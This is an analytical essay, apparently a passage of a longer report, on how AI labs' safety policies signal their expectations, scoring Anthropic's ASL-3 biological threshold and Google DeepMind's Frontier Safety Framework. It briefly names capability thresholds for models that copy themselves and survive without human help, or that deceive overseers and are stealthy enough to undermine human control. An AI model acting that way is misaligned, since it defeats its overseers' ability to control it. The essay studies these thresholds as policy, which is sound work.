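*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied costly signals to AI policy. It uses a broader definition than Spence's, which includes any statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it does not follow through. It describes four ways to incur such a price:

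- Tying hands means making a promise in front of an audience that will punish the speaker for breaking it, such as a public commitment to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a company builds testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

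A published safety policy mainly restricts what the lab can do later, so its credibility depends on what happens to a lab that goes back on it. Anthropic's withdrawal of some commitments in February 2026 is a test of how serious those consequences are.

A case study of private companies in *Decoding Intentions* discusses the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that OpenAI published with GPT-4, and Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot, Claude. The delay seems to have cost more, since Anthropic gave up early customers, whereas a report costs little unless it puts buyers off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out.

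Outsiders sometimes assume that an action was a sacrifice without asking what the alternative was worth. After OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in 2023, it offered his job to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who declined. The blogger Philipp Dubach argues that Amodei could not have made a greater sacrifice to show that Anthropic's concern for safety was more than a "brand exercise". But Amodei already ran a fast-growing company that he had co-founded, and at OpenAI he would have answered to a board that had just dismissed its chief executive. Even if refusing was a sacrifice, it was evidence of his motives and little evidence of how soon he expected powerful AI.

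Governments can give labs more reason to keep their promises. In 2026 the American government restricted access to some of Anthropic's models and then lifted the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that a letter from the Department of Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic therefore risks losing sales if it breaks those commitments. But the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls, so outsiders cannot estimate how large the risk is.

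Most policy text exposes a lab to some penalty for misstatement, but not a large one. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this case by assuming that the penalty grows as a statement gets further from the truth. Such penalties can make communication more informative. A lab that exaggerates in a safety policy might face angry employees, a lawsuit or an embarrassing comparison with its own test results, and it would have more to fear from a larger exaggeration.

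### Who is listening

The direction of a lab's bias depends on whom it is addressing. The table gives my judgement of how six audiences usually pull.

| Audience | Usually rewards sounding | Main reason | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Further from powerful AI | Distant dangers attract fewer rules | The lab wants public money, or rules that burden its rivals more |
| Investors | Nearer | Powerful AI promises large revenues | The danger threatens delays or lawsuits |
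| Recruits | Nearer | They want to work where important things are about to happen | Some avoid a lab that seems reckless |
| Customers | Nearer on usefulness, further on danger | They want capable products that will stay available | Buyers of security tools want to know about new threats |
| Rivals | Either | A claimed lead may discourage them or make them speed up | – |
| The lab's own staff | Nearer | Urgency justifies long hours | A model that reaches a threshold may delay their product, so they may prefer to find that it has not |

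These incentives change over time. A lab about to sell shares cares more about investors than it did a year earlier, so that concern biases its statements more.

A lab can be more honest in a public document, which reaches all these audiences at once, than in a private conversation. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how. Suppose a lab that claims to be near powerful AI attracts investment worth $5 billion to it if the claim is true, but only $2 billion if the claim is false, because the lab has less use for the money and investors will eventually be angry. In either case the claim brings regulation that costs the lab $3 billion. The lab would always say "near" if it spoke only to investors, and always "far" if it spoke only to regulators. In public it gains $2 billion by saying "near" when this is true and loses $1 billion when it is false, so it tells the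 truth.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and it depends on a balance between the incentives the two audiences create. If a false claim attracted investment worth $4 billion, the lab would say "near" in public whatever it believed.

An additional audience can also spoil communication that would have worked in private. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less candid if the candidate will read it. Similarly, a safety team might give its managers a frank forecast but tone it down for publication.

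### Whether warnings are marketing

Critics often say that AI companies' warnings also serve as advertisements, since a product that might be dangerous must also be powerful. On this view, a low threshold or an alarming safety report reveals little about what the lab expects.

The obvious reply is that warnings invite regulation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how quickly this happened in America. On 2 June 2026, an executive order asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release, a period that was reportedly 90 days until lobbyists intervened. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. Spencer Fane adds that the government imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic without notifying the business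 customers who depended on the models, which probably made it harder for Anthropic to sell to them.

It is hard to know how much the labs' warnings contributed to this, because the government was also in a legal battle with Anthropic over military use of its models, and officials could see for themselves what the models did. Still, by mid-2026 a lab could no longer assume that talking about danger would have no consequences for it.

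Warnings can attract both customers and regulators, so the two views are compatible. A warning's value for forecasting depends on how specific it is. A general statement that AI may one day be dangerous helps sell the product and is very hard to disprove. A statement that a particular unreleased model may have crossed a particular threshold can delay that model's release, and outsiders can later compare it with what the model does. Marketing is a weaker explanation for the specific statement, especially when the lab also gives up something valuable, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026.

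### How far one sentence should move a reader

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put a number on the effect of a sentence. Suppose a policy includes the words "our models may soon reach this threshold". A lab with short timelines, meaning one that privately expects this within two years, would have written the sentence with probability 0.8. A lab with long timelines would have written it with probability 0.6, perhaps to please investors or because other labs' policies contain something similar. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now believe that the lab has short timelines with probability

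(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

A reader who began at 50% would move to 57% after reading the sentence, and one who began at 20% would move to 25%. The sentence is evidence of what the lab believes, but much weaker evidence than its plain meaning suggests, because a lab that didn't believe it would probably have written it too.

Readers would learn more if a lab left the sentence out. A lab with short timelines omits it with probability 0.2 and a lab with long timelines with probability 0.4, so the omission lowers a reader's probability that the lab has short timelines from 50% to 33%. Once a phrase becomes standard, readers learn more from the policies that lack it.

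Repeated statements add less evidence when labs copy one another. If three labs with the same unknown outlook each wrote the sentence independently, a reader's estimate should rise from 50% to 70%. If two of them copied it from the third, the estimate should rise only to 57%, the same as after one statement. The labs' policies share many elements, and their staff read each other's work, so agreement between them is often closer to copying than to independent confirmation.

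An expensive action can be much stronger evidence of what a lab expects. Suppose a lab with short timelines would start an expensive security project with probability 0.4, and a lab with long timelines would do so with probability 0.05. Seeing the project start should raise a reader's confidence that the lab has short timelines from 50% to 89%, even though most labs with short timelines wouldn't have started one.

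Nobody can measure these probabilities in practice, but the calculation shows which one matters most. It is usually the probability that a lab would write the same thing if it did *not* expect the ability soon.

### When talk between rivals becomes costly

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow AI development for safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

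The plaintiffs, who hope to represent paying subscribers across America, argue that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

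*Decoding Intentions* warned in 2023 that signals can be costly by accident. The lab leaders' statements, posted on a social network and a website, cost almost nothing to make, but within a week their companies faced a class action. American antitrust law lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses, so the companies could end up paying a lot. Amodei had foreseen some of this risk, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

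A natural defence against the suit is that the companies' leaders were only expressing opinions and had agreed to nothing. But the better this defence works in court, the less reason anyone has to treat the leaders' statements as commitments.

Legal risk doesn't by itself make a statement better evidence of short timelines, because a lab that expects powerful AI in twenty years would face the same lawsuit. It does discourage labs from making such statements casually. It may also distort future policies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both contain passages about what their competitors do or should do. If these become rarer or vaguer after September 2026, the reason may be legal advice rather than a change in what the labs expect.

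Supporting regulation also carries political risk for lab leaders. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why industry leaders would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He suspected a conspiracy. But if regulation could ruin the labs, their leaders would be acting against their own interests by supporting it, so their support would be better evidence that they were worried.

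### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about anything a lab writes or does.

**Did the lab give something up?** The sacrifice has to be one that a lab with different expectations would not have made. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action behind it. A lab can announce a security programme without doing much, but a delayed product is harder to fake. The paper also raises the question of how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning. A practice that once set a careful lab apart may become something every lab does for appearances.

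A lab takes a risk when it lies about something outsiders can check, and readers can also learn from its silence. Suppose labs can prove how safe their models are. The lab with the safest model will publish its proof, which makes every silent lab look worse. The next safest then has a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Sobel describes this unravelling for a sender who can prove that its quality is at least as high as it claims. It requires that readers know the lab has the evidence, which they often don't.

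Whether a statement goes against a lab's interest depends on the audience. Predicting powerful AI within two years hurts a lab with regulators but helps it with investors, so a reader has to decide which audience mattered more to the lab at the time.

Outsiders can check whether a lab says the same thing to every audience by comparing its policies with its investor documents, testimony to legislators and job advertisements. Employees can sometimes compare more. For example, Anthropic staff who can see the complete text of a Risk Report could notice if the public version were misleading.

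In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Anthropic's 319-page system card for two new models in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic had made Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic gave something up by doing this, since the restriction made the product worse for some users. But those users included competitors, whom Anthropic's terms already barred from using Claude to build rival models, so a lab with no worries about self-improving AI might have done the same. The restriction is also hard to check from outside because, as the post's title implies, users may not be able to tell when it is affecting them. Anthropic did disclose it, however, in a document that regulators, customers and rivals could read. The restriction is therefore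 modest evidence that Anthropic expected its models to speed up AI research, and it would be stronger evidence if it had not also hindered Anthropic's competitors.

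## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, from 2023 to its activation in May 2025

Anthropic described a threshold for AI help with weapons of mass destruction in September 2023, published plans for the matching safeguards in October 2024, and put those safeguards into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Few thresholds have gone through all three stages, so this one allows an unusually full comparison between what a lab wrote and what happened.

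### The third safety level

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the best models of 2023, including Anthropic's own Claude 2. A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially increasing the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks alone, or by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic chose biological weapons as its "first area of effort" in testing for misuse.

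Anthropic based the level on a model's underlying ability. It did not take into account any training to refuse harmful requests, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

This policy gave a rough date for when its requirements might apply, though an if-then commitment doesn't need one. Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 requirements "may become relevant in the next year or two" and saw a "real risk" that the next generation of models would qualify. It was already preparing the safeguards. It also promised to forecast, before each training run, how likely the model was to reach the next level, but it intended those forecasts for insiders such as its executives and board.

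### The pace implied by the testing rules

The policy required tests every three months and whenever effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If better methods let a lab train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, and the lab keeps using the old amount, its effective compute has risen tenfold.

Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model that barely triggered the warning would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the real threshold. If a model triggered the warning before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

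To turn these multiples into months, a reader needs a growth rate. Anthropic supplied one in October 2024, when it estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods 2.8-fold, and the gains from improvements made after the main training run threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. At that rate, the number of months it takes effective compute to grow *k*-fold is

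12 × ln(*k*) / ln(35)

At this rate, effective compute grows 2.4-fold in three months, fourfold in 4.7 months and sixfold in 6.0 months. "A year or two" of growth would therefore place ASL-3 somewhere between 35 and 1,200 times the effective compute of the models of September 2023. These figures are approximate because the growth rate is an average for the whole industry and Anthropic called its estimate of the last component informal.

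The buffer was worth about six months of progress. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one quarterly test, only three months of the buffer would remain by the next. Progress can also outpace the trend when a lab trains a much larger model. After a fourfold jump between tests, only a factor of 1.5 would remain, or about six weeks.

Later events showed that neither six weeks nor six months is long enough to build the ASL-3 safeguards from scratch. Under the rules, Anthropic could avoid a long pause only if it started building well before any test gave a warning. Its early start is consistent with its forecast of a year or two, and is better evidence of what it expected than the test intervals, which depend on how fast models improve. A lab could choose the same intervals whether it thought the threshold was two years away or five.

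### The revisions of October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the sample tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk from all four lapses minimal.

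The omitted techniques matter for forecasting because a model that underperforms in a test looks further from the threshold than it is. The missing buffer matters more because a buffer is a forecast of how much further a model must improve before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". In the new policy, it replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

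If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it rises 5.9-fold in six months, so moving from quarterly to six-monthly tests would have used up almost all of the old buffer. The change probably does not mean that Anthropic expected slower progress, because the same document includes the 35-fold estimate and does not suggest a slowdown.

The most important revision shifted the burden of proof. Under the 2023 rules, a model needed stronger safeguards if it triggered a prespecified test. Under the new rules, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Less precise tests therefore lead to earlier safeguards.

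Anthropic foresaw in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

The company also made the threshold more specific. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers were to assume that attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. They were to compare the model's help with what was available online in 2023. This fixed baseline kept the threshold from rising as other AI models made the same information easier to find.

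### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it thought any early definition would soon be out of date. It promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. The October 2024 policy weakened this promise, but Anthropic still said it would add thresholds for ASL-4 and check any ASL-3 model against them before release.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before ASL-3 took effect. It explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did add a higher threshold for biology, which a model would reach if it enabled a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons programme, but it left the matching safeguards for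 a future update.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Opus 4 was released, drew attention to the change. A spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which were still missing. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's changelog but not in the summary on its website.

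Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since a model might be far more dangerous in biology than in hacking. But Anthropic made its 2023 promise expecting to understand the next level by the time it reached the current one. In biology, it had described the danger but had not specified how to test for it or what to do about it.

### Activation without a finding of danger

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 under ASL-2. It was confident that the model fell below the biological threshold, but results on weapons-related tests were improving, and it expected future models to soon approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that release to apply the stronger safeguards to its next top model whether or not the tests showed they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and start learning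 from experience.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on the possibility of someone making a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

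Anthropic had made a cannot-rule-out finding, meaning that it applied the threshold's safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model fell below the threshold. It had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It was still testing the model and said it might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because that model's improvements were more modest.

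### How long the safeguards took

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 on 15 October 2024 and activated the safeguards on 22 May 2025, 219 days later. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute rises more than eightfold in that time, which is more than even the full sixfold buffer would have covered.

The lead time was at least seven months. By October 2024, many of the security measures were already in place, and Anthropic had been preparing since at least September 2023, 20 months before activation. But it might have finished sooner if a model had needed the safeguards sooner, so the work may not have required all 20 months.

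The finished system resembled the plan closely. Anthropic had proposed four layers of protection against misuse:

- access rules that depend on who the user is
- filters that check requests and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring afterwards
- quick repairs when someone finds a way round the defences

All four appeared in May 2025. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate AI models trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. They targeted "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past a model's defences, because a single leaked fact would be of little use to someone making a weapon, who would need many exchanges with the model over a long period.

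Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees who wanted access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) now needed a colleague's approval each time. Another control, not in the October plan, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that limited speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

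The classifiers are better evidence of what Anthropic expected than the security measures are. Better security protects a company's trade secrets and its customers' data whatever its models can do, so Anthropic had good reasons to pay for it regardless of what it expected. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, and few customers would choose a product because it had them. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was already offering outsiders rewards for breaking the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need them. This suggests that Anthropic took seriously the chance that its next model would need them.

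### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected more testing to settle the question about Opus 4. Nine months later, it wrote that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and called biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because knowing about biology is different from being able to make a weapon.

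The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is a controlled experiment. The 2023 policy suggested dividing people of similar skill into two groups, giving only one access to the model, and comparing their success. Anthropic later supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, conducted in a real laboratory. In February 2026, it reported that the results "remain ambiguous", without giving figures. It attributed the ambiguity partly to more powerful models being available by the time such a study ends. At Anthropic's estimated rate, effective compute would grow about 14-fold during a nine-month trial.

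Faster trials would not remove the ambiguity, because laboratory work is hard and most beginners fail at it. If 5% of novices succeed at some task without a model and 10% succeed with one, the model has doubled the number of people who can do it, which could be very serious. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could easily find no clear effect even if the model were dangerous.

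The ambiguity also defeated one of the policy's purposes. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

### The late change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The October 2024 version required strong protection against most thieves, including criminal groups, terrorists and the company's own employees. A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under a government's control. The new footnote excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

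Anthropic called the revision minor and said the threat did not justify protection against employees in a position to steal the model's weights. There were few of them, so they added little to the risk. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

This argument about priorities is reasonable but has weaknesses. A single theft can give many people access to a model if the thief publishes or sells it. Outside criminals, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so stopping them depends partly on limiting what insiders can do. Anthropic's rule that a colleague must approve each access request helps with this. The company did not say how many employees the exclusion covered.

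The change was more than a clarification. On 14 May, the standard stopped covering an employee who acted alone, with no government involved, if that employee could request access to the right systems. Anthropic's best defence is that the old footnote promised to mitigate only "most insider risk", which left some room for interpretation.

Anthropic might still have met the old standard, because the policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and the company may have had some ready. The timing may also have an innocent explanation. To activate ASL-3, Anthropic had to document how it met each requirement, and people often discover a rule is badly drafted when they have to show they comply with it.

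Still, the reasons for the change applied equally in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the stricter footnote. The difference by May was that a model was about to need the standard. Other signs suggest that security was only just ready. Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary. It had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security and related work, and at activation it had 5.2%. Anthropic had also narrowed the standard once before. The 2023 version was meant to make theft expensive even for governments, while the 2024 version excluded government programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

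The change looks more like Anthropic reducing the requirement to meet a deadline than clarifying it. If so, the company was roughly right about when the model would arrive but underestimated how long it would take to protect the weights from its own staff.

### Scoring the forecast

| What Anthropic wrote | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 requirements may become relevant in a year or two (2023) | Activation after 20 months | Right |
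| A real risk that the next generation would qualify (2023) | The Claude 3 models stayed at ASL-2 | Too vague to score |
| Biology is the first area of effort (2023) | Biology led to the activation | Right |
| Tests will give warning with a sixfold buffer (2023) | Dropped in October 2024 | Wrong |
| Tests for ASL-4 will exist before an ASL-3 model (2023) | Promise dropped in March 2025 | Wrong |
| A substantial period of being unable to rule out the threshold (2024) | Began within eight months and continued in February 2026 | Right |
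| Security will cover most insider risk (2024) | Narrowed eight days before activation | Unclear |

Anthropic's predictions were good on what would happen and roughly when, but poor on how precisely the company could measure it. The midpoint of "a year or two", taken as a prediction in 2023, would have been off by only two months.

That result deserves somewhat less weight because "may become relevant" could hardly have been proved wrong, and Anthropic controlled both the release date of Opus 4 and the decision to apply ASL-3 to it. Anthropic had made that decision in principle before it knew that the tests would be inconclusive. The 20 months are therefore the time Anthropic took to decide to act, and it remains unknown when one of its models could first help a novice build a weapon.

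Anthropic introduced the safeguards provisionally, but they have lasted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the February 2026 policy commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

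## Google DeepMind's framework and its 2024 statement that the risks were still distant

Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the severe risks the framework addressed were "beyond the reach of present-day models" and that the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

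That phrase describes only the models of May 2024, but the policy itself includes a forecast. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* repeats the target of early 2025 and adds, "which we anticipate should be well before these risks materialize".

The 2024 statement is vague. It implies only an earliest date for dangerous models, so their arrival in 2026 or in 2050 would fit it equally well. Google DeepMind also had a motive for making it, since a lab that expected dangerous models within months would have had to explain why its rules would not be in place until the following year. Still, few labs have attached a date to a statement about when danger would come, and this one is close enough to a forecast to score for accuracy.

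Google DeepMind also planned to "forecast the arrival" of its thresholds to guide its preparations. Its February 2025 list of future work no longer included that plan.

### What an early warning measures

The first version of the framework had seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model would reach one if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another if it could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. It would reach a third if it could acquire money or other resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

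Google DeepMind wanted its tests to give a warning before a model reached a CCL. It aimed to repeat them whenever effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model after the main run). It would make the tests easy enough that a model would pass them before it came within one testing interval of the CCL. A model that failed would still be below the CCL when the next tests were due.

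A warning should also leave time to build safeguards. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the tests are *T* years apart and the safeguards take *S* years to build, the buffer has to be at least

*g*^(*T* + *S*)

A sixfold buffer covers only the gap between tests and leaves no time to build safeguards. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold annual growth, the buffer would have to be about 48-fold to also allow for a seven-month project like Anthropic's biological safeguards. Google DeepMind foresaw this problem and said that if a warning came before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests.

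The sixfold rule reveals little about how fast the company expected progress to be. If progress were twice as fast, the company would run the tests twice as often. The three-month rule depends on speed, because designing such a test requires estimating how much a model improves in three months of fine-tuning. But that estimate is reflected only in the difficulty of the tests, which the framework does not specify.

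The main text of version 2.0 contains neither number. Google DeepMind (2025) instead promised to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test more often or move the alert threshold (the score that triggers a warning) if progress was too fast for the buffer. This commitment is more flexible but gives outsiders even less information.

### How the levels moved

| Version | What it added | What it changed or dropped |
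|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; two levels for models that could deceive their overseers | Dropped the level for self-sustaining copies and the one for experts creating new biological threats |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Harmful manipulation | Redefined the weapons and hacking levels by expected harm; merged two hacking levels into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | A lower tier of thresholds; more security against insiders and well-resourced criminals | Moved one deception level into the lower tier and dropped the other |

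Version 2.0 also softened the promise to pause. In 2024 the company wrote that it "would" put work on hold, but in 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so.

The redefinition in version 3.0 matters most for scoring. Under version 2.0, a model reached the weapons level if it gave someone with few resources "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead defines the level by whether the help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The hacking level, which had required a tenfold reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack, now also depends on expected harm. To apply the new definitions, the company must estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how well defences would hold up, as well as what the model can do.

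Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that the new definitions identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. This is consistent with version 2.0, where the company called its levels conservative and doubted how closely they tracked real harm. But the change came seven weeks after a model had triggered the weapons alert.

### Which warnings the models set off

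Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025, was the first model to reach the alert threshold for hacking. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think, a more powerful model, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Without more study, the company could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL itself, so it added safeguards and released the model. Anthropic had made the same kind of finding about Claude Opus 4 ten weeks earlier.

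Anthropic remained uncertain, but Google DeepMind announced that November, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the new definition, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and about equally well on virology. The company kept its safeguards in place anyway.

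In hacking, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's main test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of 10 to 200 attempts. The model failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulated complete attacks, so the company concluded that it had passed the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google DeepMind had commissioned this harder set because it correctly expected the old one to become too easy soon.

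Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had the same result in hacking, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. By then the hacking alert had been in effect for about eleven months. An alert is supposed to mean that a model could reach the CCL before the next assessment, yet several assessments had passed without one doing so. Either the company's buffer was larger than it realised, or the redefinition of September 2025 had moved the CCL further away, or both, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

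Google then became more restrictive. On 30 September 2026, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In October, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that another new model would go first to vetted cyber defenders.

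Limiting access doesn't establish that either model reached a CCL, because the framework allows safeguards before that point. It is still a more costly signal than an alert, since Google gave up sales to the general public. Google may have lost less by restricting Carbon, because it was advertising that model's lead on security benchmarks at the time, and restricting a product to professional defenders is also a way to market it to them.

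### Scoring the 2024 statement

| What Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are beyond present-day models | Its much stronger model of November 2025 still reached no CCL | Right |
| The framework will be in place by early 2025 | Version 2.0 appeared in February 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in March without a safety report | Unclear |
| That will be well before the risks materialise | First alert for a model launched in March 2025; first cannot-rule-out finding in August 2025; no CCL confirmed for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 | Right for confirmed CCLs, wrong for warnings |

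The missing report makes it hard to tell whether Google met its target date. Critics told Fortune (2025) that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit. Google had labelled the release experimental, and it published a model card in April. It may well have run its tests on time, but outsiders could not see the results when the model came out.

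The last row depends on what "materialize" means. If it means that a model is known to have reached a CCL, the company had a margin of at least a year. But a lab needs safeguards as soon as it can no longer show that a model is safe without them. By that standard the margin was about six months, which is too short to call "well before".

### The lower tier of April 2026

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that would be "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains two. A model reaches the weapons TCL if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack that does this level of harm. It reaches the other if it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control.

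A model at either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The new tier does not seem to be a sign that models were approaching the CCLs. Google DeepMind added it for weapons, where Gemini 3 Pro had been below the alert threshold, but not for hacking, where models had been triggering alerts for a year.

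There is a better case that the weapons CCL had become too distant. In September 2025, Google DeepMind redefined it to cover only severe harm, and a stronger model then did not trigger an alarm that its predecessor had. The new definition left lesser but still serious dangers without a threshold, and seven months later the company created one. Its explanation that TCLs help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner" is consistent with this reading.

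The stealth TCL, by contrast, was a CCL in versions 2.0 and 3.0, defined in almost the same wording. Version 3.0 called the level "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind has since moved it to the lower tier, but now requires periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it.

Neither TCL is good evidence that the company had shortened its timelines. The weapons TCL mostly fills a gap left by an earlier revision, and the stealth TCL mostly reclassifies an old level. Google DeepMind may also have filled in the details because new laws require labs to publish their frameworks.

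### What the company says about timelines

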